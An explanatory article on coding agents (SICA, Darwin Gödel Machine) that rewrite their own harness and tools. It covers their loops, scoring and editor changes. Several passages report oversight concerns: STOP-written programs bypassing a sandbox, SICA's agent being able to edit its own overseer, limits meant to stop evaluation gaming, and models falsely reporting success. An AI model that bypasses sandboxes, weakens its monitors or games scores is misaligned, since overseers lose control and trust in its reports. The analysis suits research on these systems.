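# Coding agents that extend their own harness with self-written tools

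## What is a coding agent's harness, and what does it mean to extend it?

A coding agent is a program that does software work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, with little human help. It combines a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text, with ordinary code that sends the model instructions, runs the commands it returns and determines when the job is over. Programmers call this code the harness. Many research papers use the term "scaffold" to mean nearly the same thing.

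A harness is software, which coding agents can edit. In 2025, several research groups let agents extend their own harnesses. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the Darwin Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-agent all write their own tools, from file editors to small helper scripts, and their developers reported large gains on standard programming tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported that the share of tasks solved on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Interpreting these results requires knowing what a harness does, what the agents changed in it and what the tests measure.

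### The loop

A language model can only return text, so the harness has to open files and start programs for it. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model's reply usually contains a request to use one of those tools, such as a search for a function name. The harness runs the search on a machine that is isolated in most research set-ups, and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, whose next reply might be a request to open one of the files the search found. The cycle continues through edits and test runs until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

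The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send all the text that should influence its reply. That text has a maximum length, the context window, and whole files, broad search results and long test logs fill it quickly. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one harness. The control configuration lets the transcript grow until the window is full and then stops the run, even if the fix is half done. Other harnesses condense the transcript. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks its length after every tool result and, if it has passed a threshold, compacts it before calling the model again.

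*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes the context window of its agent, SICA. Descriptions of the tools come first, then the problem statement with the open files and a directory listing, then the running record of reasoning, tool calls and results. New material goes at the end so that the model provider can reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning, which saves money and time. For bigger jobs, the main agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, which has its own context window and returns only a short report.

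The code surrounding the model matters a lot, at least with older models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of bug-fixing tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one. Other evidence suggests that a harness's size may matter less. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines, a single tool and a history that simply grows, yet its scores fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues caution that this comparison is rough because the scores come from the developers and involve different models and dates.

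Mini-SWE-agent is also hard to classify under a strict definition. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires an agent harness to have a loop, tools, active management of the context window, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Mini-SWE-agent lets its history pile up, so it seems to fail the context requirement. The control requirement matters more for agents that change their own code. Language models sometimes report a success that never happened, so de Macedo proposes having ordinary code check the actual state instead of relying on the model's report.

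### What a tool looks like in code

A tool is a function that the model can call by name. In the Darwin Gödel Machine every tool consists of two Python functions in the agent's `tools` folder. The function `tool_info` returns a description for the model, with the tool's name, an explanation of what it does and a list of its inputs. The function `tool_function` does the work and returns a string. An invented tool that counts the lines of a file would look like this:

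```python
def tool_info():
    return {
        "name": "count_lines",
        "description": "Return the number of lines in a text file.",
        "input_schema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
                "path": {"type": "string", "description": "Full path of the file."}
            },
            "required": ["path"],
        },
    }

def tool_function(path):
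    with open(path) as f:
        return str(sum(1 for _ in f))
```

When the model's reply contains a request for `count_lines` with a path, the harness calls `tool_function` and adds the returned string to the conversation. During a task the model relies on the tool's description, so a working function with an unclear description may go unused. Small formatting errors matter too. For their runs on one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues added a warning about putting the `required` field at the wrong level of nesting, which suggests that this mistake had been breaking new tools.

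Zhang and colleagues' base agent, the hand-written version that the process starts from, has two tools. The first is a bash tool, which runs commands in a Unix shell and keeps its state between calls. The second is an editor with three commands. `view` shows an entire file with line numbers or lists a directory, `create` makes a new file unless one already exists at that path, and `edit` replaces everything in a file with new text. To correct one line of a 2,000-line file with this editor, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines again, which is slow and expensive and risks introducing errors elsewhere in the file. The researchers deliberately kept the base agent simple so that improvements would show, but this also lowers the starting score, which makes the gains look larger.

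The agent can avoid the clumsy editor by changing a single line with a shell command, and the description of the bash tool even recommends such a command for viewing part of a file. The tools that agents later write for themselves mostly make common actions shorter, harder to get wrong or less wasteful of the context window, and rarely do anything the shell could not.

### Kinds of extension

The changes an agent can make to its own tools differ mostly in how long they last. An agent tracking down a bug may write a short script to reproduce it, run the script through the shell a few times and never use it again. Live-SWE-agent builds on this habit by writing its tools during a task for use in that task.

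A tool added to the agent's own codebase is a more lasting change. Once a better editor is in the `tools` folder, every later run starts with it, and its description takes up room in the context window even on tasks where the tool is useless.

An agent can also change its workflow without adding a new tool. It might rewrite its harness to try again after a failed attempt, or to produce several candidate fixes and have another model choose among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed both its tools and its workflow.

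Extending the harness does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model replies. Whatever the agent has gained is in readable code, which a person can inspect, undo or try with a different model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes improving the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than training the model further.

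A second survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), separates changes to the agent from changes to the code it is working on. A correct bug fix shows that the agent solved one task, but showing that the agent improved requires evidence that it kept some change and did better afterwards because of it. By this standard, a throwaway script counts as an improvement to the agent only if the agent reuses it, in the same task or a later one, and benefits from doing so.

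### The two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on self-modifying agents comes from two sets of programming tasks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task begins with a real issue, usually a bug report, that the project's developers have since fixed. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem.

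Two sets of tests score the agent's work automatically. Tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it check whether the agent has solved the issue. Tests that passed both before and after check whether it has broken anything else. The agent sees neither set and has to pass every test in both. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue shows the crash, and the hidden test calls the function with the same input and checks the answer.

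"Verified" means that developers screened the tasks for faults. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewing each task, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. In one faulty task, a solution could pass the tests only if its warning message matched an exact wording that the issue never mentioned. Most of the 500 tasks in the final set are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take a developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

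OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. All the leading models it tested could also reproduce details of some tasks from memory, including the original fixes. Memorisation distorts comparisons between models the most. Two harnesses around the same frozen model share whatever that model has memorised, so the difference between their scores is less affected, although the faulty tests still limit how high either can score.

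Polyglot is smaller and covers more languages. Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool Aider, built it from 225 of the hardest exercises on Exercism, a site for people learning to program. The exercises are in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and most ask for a solution from scratch in a single file. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model on the public leaderboard gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the test errors after the first. Zhang and colleagues counted only the first attempt and showed the agent no test results, so their Polyglot scores are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

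In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the agent never sees the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified while it works on a task. Between rounds, however, a separate model receives the hidden tests along with the record of a failed task, and suggests improvements to the harness. An agent could therefore, in principle, end up with answers written into its code. They checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no such answers.

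The program that runs SWE-bench's tests is also called a harness, which causes some confusion. It wraps the whole agent to grade it. The agent's own harness is the code around the model that lets it act, and a self-modifying agent is supposed to edit only that code.

### Where the idea came from

The thought of a program that rewrites itself for the better is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave it a rigorous form. His machine is a program *p* that contains both a problem solver and a searcher for mathematical proofs. Its aim is to maximise a utility *u*, typically the total reward that it can expect from the present moment until the end of its life:

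u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here *s* is the current state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, *r* the reward at each time step and *T* the last step. The searcher generates possible rewrites of *p* and looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving *p* as it is. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of *p*, including the proof searcher. Leaving *p* as it is would mean continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber uses this to show that each accepted rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources.

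The drawback is that the machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Some of these benefits are unprovable, by Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems, and many others would take too long to prove. Requiring proof is unworkable for a coding agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that helps the agent in one set-up and confuses it in another. The agent can learn this only by trying the tool. Their system therefore has the agent make a change and run the benchmark again, and it uses the score instead of a proof to judge the change. This works only if the score measures what it is meant to measure.

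Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had already tried something similar with a language model. They wrote a short "improver", a program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, has GPT-4 write several candidate improvements and returns the one with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own source code to improve. Each new version is I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L), where *L* is the language model and *û* is the average score of an improver's results on a set of tasks. GPT-4 wrote versions that used known search methods such as genetic algorithms, and a few that bypassed the sandbox. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the rewriting made results worse. STOP rewrote only one small program, though, and tested it on compact algorithmic puzzles. It did not work in a repository and could not take on arbitrary software work.

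Two later systems came closer. The descriptions here come from Robeyns and colleagues, who had an interest in distinguishing their own agent from both. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a "meta-agent" rewrites a second agent, which does the tasks. The meta-agent can edit only a single function, in a special language for combining prompts, and it never changes itself. Gödel Agent changes itself while it runs, using tools that read and adjust its own logic. Those tools can access only small parts of the agent, and its developers tested it on language understanding and mathematics but not programming.

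The choice of tasks matters because rewriting a harness is a programming job. An agent that has become better at repairing Python projects might well be better at editing its own code, but there is no particular reason to expect this of one that has become better at mathematics questions. Zhang and colleagues call this link between coding skill and self-editing a key assumption of their work. In 2025, both they and Robeyns and colleagues started with an agent that could already read, write and run code, and had it modify its own Python codebase. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change the outer procedure that stores the finished versions and picks which of them to modify next.

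## How does an agent rewrite its own code between rounds of testing?

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) appeared in April and May 2025. In both systems, the agent edits its own code before anyone gives it real work. An outer program tests a version of the agent and stores its code and results in an archive. It then starts one of the stored versions and prompts it to improve a copy of its own code. The copy becomes a new version, and the cycle repeats. SICA and DGM differ in which stored version does the editing, how it finds something to fix, and how much of the surrounding system it can change.

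### SICA's loop

In outline, SICA works like this:

```
for i = 0 to n − 1:
    test version i on all benchmarks and store the results
    best = the stored version with the highest utility so far
    best edits a copy of its own code, which becomes version i + 1
```

The utility is a number that combines success, cost and speed. The best version does the editing, not the newest, which limits the damage from a bad edit. If version 5 is worse than version 4, version 4 edits again in the next round, and the failed attempt stays in the archive as an example of what to avoid. However, SICA tests each version only once, so a version with a lucky score keeps editing until another version beats that score.

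The archive is an ordinary folder on disk. The project's README, reproduced in the software index entry *self_improving_coding_agent* (Ecosyste.ms), shows one subfolder per version. Each subfolder contains that version's code, its result on every benchmark problem, detailed records of its runs and the logs of its self-editing.

In the main run, Robeyns and colleagues tested each version on four sets of problems. They drew 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming questions. They built the other two sets from the history of real Python projects. In the file-editing set, the agent has to change a file until it matches the developers' next saved version. In the navigation set, it has to find the line that defines a given function or other symbol. An agent needs both skills when it works on its own code.

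### The agent that SICA starts from

SICA's base agent can open a file, which places the text in its context window, and close or overwrite it. It can also run shell commands and use a simple calculator. Other tools let it submit an answer, return a result from a sub-agent, leave a sub-agent early, or extract summary statistics about each version in the archive.

Robeyns and colleagues call this starting point "a sophisticated coding agent", while their README describes a minimal agent that can "just about perform the meta-improvement task". Both descriptions are fair, because the agent begins with an elaborate structure of sub-agents and oversight but can edit a file only by rewriting all of it.

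The main agent does no substantive work. It can look at files and directories to get its bearings, and it passes the job on to sub-agents:

- The software developer writes code. Its prompt asks it to read the documentation first, try out designs on small examples, make the smallest effective edit, test the result and clean up after itself.
- The problem solver handles questions that need a plan and a quick answer. Its prompt asks for the simplest approach that could work.
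- The reasoning agent advises the others on hard points. It runs on o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, while the other agents run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One round of self-editing can take the main agent about an hour, so it helps that the sub-agents' long records of file contents and failed attempts stay out of its context window.

### One round of self-editing

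Robeyns and colleagues print the record of a typical round, which took about ten minutes and cost a little over $6. The main agent first called a sub-agent to explore the archive of earlier versions. The sub-agent compared these versions, looked at the problems they had done best and worst on, and read the notes and change log that came with the code. It then consulted the reasoning agent twice and recommended a feature.

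The main agent gave the recommendation to a software developer agent, which read the relevant files, wrote a new component called DiffSummarizer, and wrote tests for it. When the tests failed, the developer agent decided that a test case was wrong, corrected it, and reran the tests, which then passed. It also recorded the change in the log, which later versions can read.

Next, the main agent asked another software developer to check the work independently. The developer tried to start the complete modified agent on a small job, but the command failed after two minutes. It then used a script to test only the new component, and the script ran without trouble.

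These checks are weak evidence that the agent improved. The agent wrote its own tests and changed one of them after a failure, and the record contains no successful run of the complete modified agent. SICA relies on the benchmarks to show whether the change helped, so a bad idea wastes a long editing session and a full round of tests before the system discovers it.

Early ideas also shape later ones. Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get the agent to propose changes that were both new and feasible, and many of its proposals were variations on what it had already tried. They give the example of a run that fixates on caching open files, where a poor first idea makes the later ones worse. This may happen because the agent reads its own history before each proposal.

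### The overseer

An agent that works unattended for an hour can get stuck in a loop or drift away from its task. SICA therefore uses a separate language model, called an overseer, to check the run about every 30 seconds. The overseer receives a map of which agent called which sub-agent, along with their messages, tool calls and results, so it can detect when one sub-agent repeats work that another has finished.

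At each check, the overseer fills in a form recording whether the agent is making progress or looping, and whether any agent needs a message or should be cancelled. It also sets the time of its next check and leaves notes for itself. Its messages appear directly in the running agent's context window.

Robeyns and colleagues require the overseer to warn an agent at least once before cancelling it, and to tell the parent agent why it did so. They also ask it to cancel sparingly, because a replacement usually has to start from scratch. In their example, a software developer agent kept looping while trying to install a program and did not respond to a warning. The overseer cancelled it and suggested that the parent start another one with clearer instructions.

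Under a rule that applies only to self-editing, the overseer must step in at once if the agent tests a tool it has just changed by calling it from its own running code. The running program loaded its code before the edit, so the call would probably use the old tool and wouldn't test the new one. The overseer tells the agent to start a fresh copy of itself or write a separate test script.

The overseer serves both practical and safety purposes, since a researcher can instruct it to cancel an agent for any kind of behaviour. However, the agent could edit the overseer's code.

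### What SICA's utility formula rewards

For each benchmark problem, SICA computes

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1. The cost part falls to zero at $10, and the time part falls to zero at 300 seconds, when SICA also stops the agent. SICA halves the utility of any run that reaches this time limit.

The starting version of SICA spent an average of $1.91 and 130 seconds per problem. The table shows the formula's result for a run with those figures that solved the problem, a run with the same figures that didn't, and a run that had spent $5 and fixed the bug before it hit the time limit.

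| Run | Score part | Cost part | Time part | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 130 s for $1.91 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Unsolved in 130 s for $1.91 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Solved, but timed out at $5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.31 after halving |

Solving a problem adds 0.5 to the score, which is also the most that cost and time can add together. Saving a minute or $2 adds 0.05. A version that is one minute faster on average therefore gains as much as one that solves ten more problems per hundred.

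In the last two rows, a quick failure earns slightly more than a slow success. An agent that gave up on every problem immediately, at no cost, would earn 0.5 each time. At the average cost and time above, an agent that makes a real attempt at each problem has to solve about 31% of them to earn more. SICA's starting version did so on average across the four sets, and Robeyns and colleagues report no version that started giving up. On a benchmark where most attempts fail, though, the formula could favour an agent that tries less.

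Speed can also raise the benchmark score, because SICA stops each run after five minutes and an agent that edits files faster may finish problems it would otherwise have run out of time to solve. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the short limit probably lowered the starting scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost.

The utility only determines which version of the agent makes the next edit and which code that version starts from. The agent does not learn from it the way a model learns in training.

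### DGM's loop

DGM judges a version by the share of benchmark tasks it solves, and ignores cost and speed. Zhang and colleagues note that the better versions do cost more to run than the base agent, although some expensive versions did worse than cheaper ones. The loop looks like this:

```
archive = the base agent and its score
repeat for 80 new versions:
    draw a parent from the archive at random, with weighted chances
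    o1 studies a task that the parent failed and writes an improvement request
    the parent edits a copy of its own code to meet the request
    test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well
    if the child can still edit code, add it and its score to the archive
```

The system works on two children at a time for SWE-bench and four at a time for Polyglot.

### How DGM chooses a parent

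Each version in the archive has a weight, which depends on its score and on the number of working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 · (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

In DGM, a version's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in the weight is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It reaches one half at a score of 0.5, and the constant 10 sets its steepness. Between scores of 0.2 and 0.5, ten extra percentage points roughly double the weight. The other factor halves the weight when a version has one working child and cuts it to a fifth when it has four.

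Suppose that the archive holds three versions:

| Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

DGM is less likely to choose the best version than the one that scored 0.40, because it has already tried four changes to the best version and none to the other. Without the children factor, the best version would have a 61% chance of being chosen, and under SICA's rule it would be chosen every time.

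Only working children affect a parent's weight. If a parent's edits keep producing broken agents, DGM is as likely as before to choose it again. This makes some sense, since a broken child gives little information about whether the parent was a good starting point.

Each weak version has a small chance of becoming the next parent, but an archive can contain many of them. If ten more versions with a score of 0.20 and no children joined the three in the table, the weak versions together would have a 59% chance of being picked, and the best version's chance would drop to 11%. A DGM run can therefore spend much of its effort modifying agents other than its best one.

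The fixed midpoint of 0.5 also works less well for high scores. The curve flattens near the top of the scale, so versions with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 would have almost the same weight. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, replaces the fixed midpoint with the average score of the three best versions, which rises as the archive improves.

### From a failed task to a GitHub issue

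To find something for the chosen parent to improve, DGM sends a record of one of its failed tasks to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time. The record contains the parent's source code, the log of its attempt, the task text, the parent's submitted code change, the test results and the hidden tests.

o1 writes its diagnosis in a fixed format. It summarises what the agent tried and where it ran into trouble, lists possible improvements and selects one. It then suggests how to build that improvement into the existing code and rewrites the proposal as a GitHub issue. For example, o1 might propose an editor command that replaces one passage of a file instead of the entire file.

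In the final step, the parent agent receives an issue and a repository, as in a SWE-bench task, except that the repository contains its own code. It therefore needs no special procedure for editing itself.

The instructions to o1 contain a good deal of human engineering knowledge. Zhang and colleagues require improvements that would help in any repository and discourage fixes tailored to one task. They warn against endless loops, which can leave the agent hanging. They advise o1 to alter an existing tool where possible and not to write workflows that force the model to use a particular tool, because the model is already good at picking the right one. They add that unusual tools may need an explanation in the agent's prompt.

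The parent then makes the requested edits in an isolated environment with a strict time limit. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this stage in all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, while the finished agents use o3-mini for the Polyglot tests.

### Testing the child

A child may be worse than its parent, or it may not work at all. For example, one mistake in the code that passes tool requests from the model to the shell could leave the agent unable to edit anything, including its own code. DGM therefore keeps only children that run and can still edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues found that 51.3% of the new agents met this condition.

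Testing every child on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would be expensive, so most are tested on only a few. The first stage has 10 tasks and mainly checks whether the child still works. Children that pass are tested on 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and is one of the two best versions in the archive is tested on another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child must solve over 40% of its first 10 tasks to reach the larger set of 50.

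The first 10 SWE-bench tasks all come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Only the last 140 include other projects, such as the astronomy library Astropy. Zhang and colleagues based their selection on an existing small version of the benchmark that is meant to represent the whole, but in the early stages, an agent's first 60 results depend on how well it handles two codebases.

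Test scores depend partly on luck. If the tasks behave like independent trials, a version that solves 40% of them in the long run will usually score between about 28% and 52% on a set of 60. With 200 tasks, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Zhang and colleagues set the 40% threshold after looking at the noise in their preliminary runs, and they use the larger set for the versions where a precise score matters most.

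### Why weak versions stay in the archive

A DGM child enters the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, as long as it can still edit code. The reasoning comes from research on open-ended search, in which a poor solution may contain an idea that becomes useful only after further changes. For example, a new editing tool might lower the score because its description confuses the model, and a later version of the agent could fix the description and benefit from the tool.

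In the SWE-bench run, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but DGM later built its best agent from that line. Sakana AI, which developed DGM with a university laboratory, writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that a simpler search that always builds on the best version might have discarded some of these ancestors.

Keeping weak versions also lets DGM try the same idea several times. Many agents tried to build a more precise editor, and their scores varied widely with how they wrote it. A search that keeps only one line of descent has to continue from the first editor it accepts.

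The two dips are only modest evidence for keeping weak versions. They come from a single run, and part of each drop could be the sampling noise described above, in which case the weak agent was never much worse than its parent. In a more direct test, a version of DGM that always modified its best agent, as SICA does, had a lower final score than standard DGM on both benchmarks.

### What the agents could not edit

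The agents could not change the language model in either system. In DGM, they also could not change the rules for storing versions and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues keep those rules in `DGM_outer.py` in their code repository, separate from the agent's main file and its `tools` folder.

DGM also cannot change its diagnosis step, so it improves itself only in a limited sense. The parent writes the new code, but o1 decides what that code should do, following instructions that people wrote. An agent that becomes a better programmer will carry out requests more reliably, but the requests themselves will not get better. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call this step a bottleneck, and they had to rewrite it by hand before DGM made real progress on tasks outside programming. Their follow-up system lets the agent edit the procedure that proposes changes. Its starting instruction is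 to modify any part of the codebase.

Even there, the agent in the main experiments does not control the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of rounds or the choice of parents. Zhang and colleagues say they set these limits for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

SICA set looser limits on what the agent could change. Robeyns and colleagues say that it can improve its tools, sub-agents and oversight. In the file tree that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the code for the overseer and the benchmarks is inside the agent's own source folder, while the script that runs the loop is outside it. The changes that Robeyns and colleagues list for their main run mostly concern file editing and code search. If a version had weakened its overseer, the edit would have stayed in the archive with the rest of that version's code, but a person would have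 had to look for it.

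## Which tools did the agents write for themselves?

DGM's best agent on SWE-bench still had only the two tools it started with, a bash tool and a file editor. Of the six changes that separate it from the base agent, two rebuilt the editor and four changed the code that runs the model and checks its work. SICA added more separately named tools, nearly all for editing files or finding code. Zhang and colleagues print the code of the changes behind their best agents, while Robeyns and colleagues describe each SICA update in a sentence or two. This makes it much easier to see what DGM's changes do and where they go wrong.

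### DGM's rebuilt editor

DGM first gave the editor's `view` command an optional input, `view_range`, which takes a first and a last line number. The model can now load ten lines without filling its context window with the rest of the file. The editor also cuts off long output, so before this change the model might never have seen the lines it needed in a long file. The shell could already read a range of lines, so the change mainly made a common action easier.

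The second change to the editor removed the `edit` command, which overwrote the whole file, and put `str_replace` in its place. The model now supplies the text it wants to replace (`old_str`) and the new text (`new_str`). The editor counts how often the old text occurs in the file:

```
0 times:         write nothing, report that the text was not found
exactly once:    put new_str in its place and save the file
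more than once:  write nothing, report the number of matches
```

This saves the model from copying out every line that it doesn't want to change.

### One bug fix with both editors

Suppose that a 600-line file, `/repo/pager.py`, contains these two functions:

```python
def full_pages(items, size):
    return len(items) // size

def page_count(items, size):
    return len(items) // size
```

The first is correct because it counts only full pages. The second should also count a partly filled last page, so that 21 items at 10 per page make 3 pages, not 2. Changing its last line to `return (len(items) + size - 1) // size` fixes this.

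With the original editor, the model views the file, which adds all 600 lines to its context window. It then sends a request like this:

```python
{"command": "edit", "path": "/repo/pager.py",
 "file_text": "(all 600 lines, one of them changed)"}
```

At roughly ten tokens per line (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the model writes about 6,000 tokens to change about 20. The editor overwrites the file and reports success whatever the new text contains. If the model leaves out a function near the end, the agent finds out only if a test fails. If the editor showed the model only part of the file, the model has to write lines it has never seen.

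With the new editor, the model can view just the lines around the bug and send a much shorter request:

```python
{"command": "str_replace", "path": "/repo/pager.py",
 "old_str": "return len(items) // size",
 "new_str": "return (len(items) + size - 1) // size"}
```

This text occurs twice, so the editor leaves the file alone and returns an error with the number of matches. An editor that simply changed the first match would have broken `full_pages` and left the bug in place. The model can try again with the function's first line included, which makes the text unique:

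```python
{"command": "str_replace", "path": "/repo/pager.py",
 "old_str": "def page_count(items, size):\n    return len(items) // size",
 "new_str": "def page_count(items, size):\n    return (len(items) + size - 1) // size"}
```

If the model types two spaces of indentation where the file has four, the editor again writes nothing and reports that it could not find the old text. The model then has to reread the lines and copy them exactly.

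Each of these errors requires an extra call to the model, and they are not rare. In *SWE-Edit*, a study separate from the DGM paper, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested an editor of this type on SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5, 93.4% of edits went through without a formatting error, compared with 76% to 82% for three other models. They also found that replacing a whole file works better when a change restructures much of it. DGM's best SWE-bench agent gave up that option. Its `create` command doesn't accept the path of an existing file, so a complete rewrite has to go through the shell.

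### The same feature, built two ways

Zhang and colleagues compare two of the DGM agents that tried to make editing more precise, which they call node 6 and node 24 after their positions in the archive. Node 24 has the `str_replace` editor described above. The request behind node 6 was for an editor that could change single lines or short pieces of text, with a safeguard to confirm that the surrounding code stayed intact. (The paper prints the two requests under each other's headings, judging by the code that follows.)

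Node 6 kept the old `edit` command and added two inputs. One sets the type of edit: whole file, line or token. The other is a list of actions, such as deleting line 40 or replacing one piece of text with another. For line and token edits, the editor compares the old and new versions of the file before saving, and rejects the edit in any of these cases:

- The two versions are less than 30% similar overall.
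- The number of lines has changed by more than half.
- The first three lines, or the last three, are less than 70% similar to what they were.

These rules can block harmless edits. For example, suppose a file begins with `import os`, `import re` and `import sys` on separate lines. Adding `import json` above them shifts them down, which lowers the similarity of the first three lines to about 62%, so the editor would reject the edit.

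The rules also let harmful edits through. A token edit replaces every occurrence of the old text without checking that the text occurs only once. In `pager.py`, it would have changed both functions, and two altered lines in a file of 600 barely affect the similarity. Line edits require correct line numbers, which shift after every insertion, and node 6 can only get the new numbers by viewing the whole file again.

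Node 6 scored 23.3% on SWE-bench and node 24 scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the different implementations, and many later agents in the archive descend from node 24. But node 24 also started from a better editor, since the printed changes show that its parent could already view part of a file, while node 6 started from the original editor. The agents were probably tested on different numbers of tasks too, since 23.3% matches 14 solved out of 60 and 40.5% matches 81 out of 200. The gap is too wide to be sampling noise alone, but this comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the editing method.

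The model may also have been trained to use an editor like node 24's. *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, a post by Bloop, a company that builds coding agents, states that Anthropic trained its models to use bash and an editor called `str_replace_editor`. Bloop was using Claude 4 Sonnet, a later model than DGM's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic trained the earlier model the same way, node 24 had an advantage that has little to do with how well its editor was designed.

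### Checks and extra attempts

The base agent gave the model one attempt at a task and submitted whatever was in the repository at the end, even if the model had changed nothing. DGM added a function that rejects the patch (the record of all file changes) if it is empty or changes only tests. The harness then resets the repository and starts a new attempt with a note about what went wrong. It makes at most three attempts.

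The function treats a file as a test if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This suits Django and Sphinx, which supply the first 60 SWE-bench tasks, because both keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. Astropy keeps tests deeper in its code, so the function would count a file such as `astropy/io/fits/tests/test_table.py` as ordinary source code. The function would also accept a patch that contains only a leftover script for reproducing the bug.

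Another change deals with conversations that outgrow the context window. The hand-written code had only a placeholder for this error. In the new version, the harness asks the model to summarise all but the last two messages, then continues with the summary and those two messages. According to a comment in the new code, tool results stay as they are for accuracy, but the code preserves only those in the last two messages. The summary request can also be too long, since it includes the text of nearly the whole conversation. If the request fails, the harness keeps the first message and the last two and drops the rest.

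A single attempt depends partly on luck, and a patch that looks reasonable may break something that worked before, so DGM's agent began to produce several candidate patches. The harness runs the project's existing tests on each valid candidate to check for these regressions. A model then compares the candidates and their test reports and chooses one. The harness stops only when it has three valid patches or has tried three times, so in practice it makes three attempts at every task, even if the first patch passes every test, which is expensive.

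This version also gave the model misleading instructions. Before each new attempt, the harness prompted the model to try a different approach, on the grounds that earlier attempts had not produced enough valid solutions. If the first patch was correct, this pushed the model away from it.

The last of the six changes fixed much of this. Each new attempt now starts with the earlier patches, their test scores and their test reports. The harness also picks the candidate with the best test score, and asks a model to choose only when there is a tie. Before this change, the model could choose a patch that broke more tests than another. Ties are probably common, though. The existing tests mostly check that nothing else has broken, so several patches can pass them all without fixing the bug.

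### What changed on Polyglot

The best agent from DGM's separate run on Polyglot also makes up to three attempts and shows the model the results of earlier ones. Unlike the SWE-bench agent, it stops as soon as it passes the tests it can run in its working folder, which are not the hidden tests that determine its score.

The agent's first attempt at reading test output counted each "PASS" or "ok" as a passed test and each "FAIL" or "not ok" as a failed one. Every "not ok" therefore also counted as a pass, as did any word containing "ok", such as "book" or "token". In a comment, the agent noted that someone might want to write a better version.

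A later change did so for Python, JavaScript and Rust, and kept the crude count as a fallback. It also expanded the report for the next attempt to include individual test results, up to five error messages and fixed advice, such as dealing with runtime errors first. The harness still records an attempt as the best so far only if its test run succeeds. If all three attempts fail, it submits the last one, even if an earlier attempt passed more tests.

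The Polyglot agent's editor gained line-range viewing and string replacement, as on SWE-bench, but kept the command for overwriting a whole file. It also gained `insert`, which adds text at a given line, and `undo_edit`, which reverses the last edit.

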